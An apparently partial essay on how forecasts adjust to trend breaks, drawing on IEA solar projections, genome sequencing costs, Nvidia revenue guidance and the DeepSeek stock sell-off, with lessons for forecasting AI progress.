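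The agency's latest revision is downward. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports a 5% cut, partly because of slowdowns in China and the United States. The lower of the two scenarios in TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* (2025) averages 540 GW of additions a year to 2035. That is close to the 2024 level, so it implies that annual additions will grow little over the decade. The agency's long run of low projections is a good reason to bet against this, but solar growth has to level off at some point, and we can't tell from that record when it will.

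### The cost of sequencing a genome

Early estimates of the cost of reading the human genome also changed greatly. In 1985 the estimate was about $100 million. Three years later, the US National Academy of Sciences outlined a fifteen-year project at $200 million a year, for a total of $3 billion, thirty times the earlier estimate. Planners revised the estimate before large-scale sequencing had begun, by working out what the job would involve.

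The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked costs at its sequencing centres since 2001. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, gives the full series. Because the series records costs rather than forecasts, the table shows what a forecaster would have predicted by extending each trend from its first and last values.

| Trend | Cost halved every | Extrapolated cost | Actual cost |
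|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | 20 months | $1.3 million in October 2011 | $7,743 |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | 5 months | $20 in April 2015 | $4,211 |

The extrapolation from before the break was too high by a factor of about 170, and the one from after it was too low by a factor of about 210. A forecaster who missed the break and then adopted the new trend in full would have been badly wrong both times.

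The cost of sequencing fell by 57% between October 2007 and January 2008. The largest earlier fall between quarterly figures was 29%, so the break was clear without a statistical test. The cause was also known, since NHGRI dates the break to the centres' switch from the older Sanger method to "second-generation" machines. Detection therefore took a single quarter, compared with seven months or more for a typical change in the ECI trend.

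It was much harder to know how long the rapid fall would last. In 2015 the cost dropped by 68% in one quarter, even more than in early 2008, and a new high-throughput machine from the company Illumina was again the cause. This time the fall stopped at once. The cost was $1,363 after the drop and $1,392 in August 2019. (The printed series repeats two of the 2015 values in 2016, so the drop may have come a year later.) A forecaster with one quarter of data couldn't have distinguished the start of a four-year slide from a one-time drop, and would have had to ask how much the new machines could still improve.

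From October 2011 to May 2022, the cost halved every 34 months, slower than before the break. If the original trend had continued, a genome would have cost about $14,000 in May 2022 instead of $562. The gap between the actual cost and the original trend had therefore shrunk from a factor of 170 to about 26. This looks like a level shift spread over four years, the pattern that matheus popst suggested for AI progress since 2024.

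The way the cost was estimated also changed at the break. NHGRI estimates the cost of a genome from the cost of raw sequence and the number of times a machine has to read each part. It assumes six readings for the Sanger method but 30 for machines that read short fragments. The figures from 2008 onwards also assume that a finished human genome is available as a guide, which makes the job easier. A rough bound shows that these changes could not have produced the break. The estimated cost fell by a factor of 920 in four years, whereas the old trend implied a factor of 5.5. Even if the later figures were ten times too low, the cost would still have fallen by a factor of 92.

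### Nvidia's guidance of May 2023

Nvidia makes most of the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. On 24 May 2023, Nvidia (2023) reported quarterly revenue of $7.19 billion and forecast $11.00 billion for the next quarter. Analysts had expected a little over $7 billion for that quarter, so Nvidia's forecast was more than 50% higher.

The analysts were right to change their estimates immediately. A company can see its own orders and supply, and Nvidia's guidance typically comes with a range of plus or minus 2%. Suppose an analyst's own estimate had a standard error of 10% and the guidance had one of 2%. By the formula for refitting a rate, with no drift, she should move

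$$\frac{0.10^2}{0.10^2+0.02^2} \approx 96\%$$

of the way to the company's figure. In the earlier ECI example, the forecaster moved only 36% of the way because her new measurement was noisier than her old estimate.

Analysts' estimates of Nvidia's quarterly revenue caught up within a year. Fortune (2024) reports that the company's guidance in May 2024 was about $28 billion, against an average forecast of $26.8 billion. The gap had narrowed to less than 5%, and analysts now expected almost four times as much revenue as they had a year earlier. In November 2026 the guidance was $130 billion, against a consensus of about $125 billion, according to Business Today's *Nvidia Q3 earnings*. Revenue for the quarter just ended was also about 6% above expectations, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia Doubled Its Revenue to $115.8 Billion*. The estimates in these reports were all slightly too low, so an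 analyst could probably have done slightly better by adding a few percent to hers.

Guidance for one quarter couldn't tell her how fast revenue would grow afterwards.

| Quarter ending in April | Revenue | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $7.2 billion | |
| 2024 | $26 billion | 260% |
| 2025 | $44.1 billion | 69% |
| 2026 | $81.6 billion | 85% |

The last two revenue figures come from Nvidia's own results, and the 2024 figure follows from the growth reported a year later. An analyst in 2024 who treated the rise as a one-time jump to a new plateau would have forecast 2025 revenue 41% too low. One who assumed another year of 260% growth would have forecast about $94 billion, more than twice the actual figure. As with sequencing, growth in the fastest year was a poor guide to growth in later years, although Nvidia's growth stayed very high.

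### The DeepSeek sell-off

DeepSeek claimed that its reasoning model R1 had been far cheaper to build than competing American models. On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. Reuters, in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Hawaii Tribune-Herald), put the loss in market value at $593 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street. Bloomberg's report, carried by The Edge Singapore, gives $589 billion and a previous record of about $279 billion.

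Investors feared that companies would buy fewer chips if they could build good models cheaply. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at the investment firm Annex Wealth Management, said that DeepSeek's success, if real, could mean less demand for chips, power plants and large data centres. The losses fit this explanation, since shares in the chipmakers Broadcom and Marvell fell by 17% and 19%, while shares in Microsoft, which buys chips, fell by only 2%. A Jefferies analyst quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia share price plummets as it loses more than $600B in valuation* was more cautious and expected pressure on chip stocks until the effect on demand became clearer.

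The counter-argument is that cheaper AI raises the demand for chips. The economist William Stanley Jevons made the same point about coal in 1865, when he observed that more efficient steam engines had increased its use. Suppose the computing needed for a given piece of AI work falls by a factor of k, its price falls equally, and the amount of work people want rises by a factor of k to the power ε. The total demand for computing then changes by a factor of

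$$k^{\varepsilon-1}$$

With a tenfold saving and an ε of 0.5, people use about three times as much AI but need 68% less computing. With an ε of 1.5, they use 32 times as much AI and need about three times as much computing. The dispute is therefore about whether ε is above or below 1. R1 provided evidence about k but very little about ε.

Nvidia called R1 "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling", according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Test-time scaling means using more computing power when a model answers a question. If reasoning models need more computing power for each answer, demand for it could grow even if users don't ask many more questions. Nvidia had a commercial interest in that interpretation, but the technical point is correct.

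Chip sales kept rising. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2025 was 69% higher than a year earlier. Nvidia (2025) reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the quarter to October, up from $35.1 billion a year earlier, and said that demand for computing was growing in both training and use. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports revenue of $115.8 billion for the same quarter a year later. The company did lower its guidance for one quarter by about $8 billion in the spring of 2025 because of new export controls.

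So anyone who had forecast a fall in chip demand over those two years was wrong, but the investors who sold didn't necessarily make a mistake. If a collapse in demand would have halved Nvidia's value, a 17% fall implies only that the probability of a collapse had risen by about 34 percentage points. Investors could have believed this and still thought demand would probably hold up. We also can't tell from later revenue what Nvidia would have sold if AI had stayed expensive, and customers had probably placed many of the orders for early 2025 before R1 came out.

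A better criticism relies only on what investors knew at the time. R1 had been public for a week before the sell-off, and AI stocks had rallied midweek on news of Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres. The sell-off came after DeepSeek's assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. The downloads showed that many people wanted to use a cheap AI model, which is mild evidence for the counter-argument. Some of the delay may have been reasonable, because investors needed time to judge whether DeepSeek's claims were true. Still, many of them were probably reacting to the attention R1 was getting rather than to new information about the demand for chips.

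### How far the comparison with AI goes

Solar installations and company revenues are easier to measure than AI capability. PV Tech's *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records* notes that the IEA counted almost 135 GW of new solar capacity for 2020, while the research company BloombergNEF counted 141 GW. Those counts differ by about 4%, whereas METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview spanned a factor of more than six. The cost of a genome is somewhere in between in ease of measurement, because NHGRI estimates it from audited costs and a few published assumptions. An AI forecaster who moved 96% of the way to each new benchmark result, as Nvidia's analysts could with guidance, would mostly be reacting to noise.

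The forecasts in these episodes also changed at very different speeds. Share prices change every second, Nvidia gives guidance every quarter, and the IEA publishes its main outlook once a year. But a share price combines expected demand with interest rates, market mood and guesses about what other investors will do, and nobody has to explain a change. A published AI forecast is more like the IEA's outlook, since it comes with an explicit model that others can criticise.

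The IEA revised its coal projections quickly, even on an annual schedule. Pielke shows that the outlooks of 2006–2008 projected a massive increase in coal power, and that the IEA had cut this substantially by 2010. Its solar projections, published on the same schedule, were too low for much longer. Koomey identified a more likely cause than the schedule, a model in which policy is the main driver of growth. Publishing that model's results every month would not have fixed the solar projections.

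These cases are also a biased sample, because they are famous for dramatic changes, and in three of the four, change was faster than the forecasts or trends. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer find that the IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. The agency's climate scenarios overestimated nuclear power, and Pielke finds that actual generation has been below every one of them since 2010. An AI forecaster therefore can't conclude from solar power and Nvidia that surprises usually come from faster progress.

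Good results can also make a poor rule look sound. In 2015, a forecaster who extrapolated solar's recent growth would have done far better than the IEA. Had she applied the same rule to gene sequencing in 2011, she would have wrongly predicted that a genome would cost $20 by the spring of 2015. To tell the two cases apart, she had to understand whether the change came from costs that kept falling as production grew, as in solar, or from a new generation of machines whose largest gains came early, as in sequencing.
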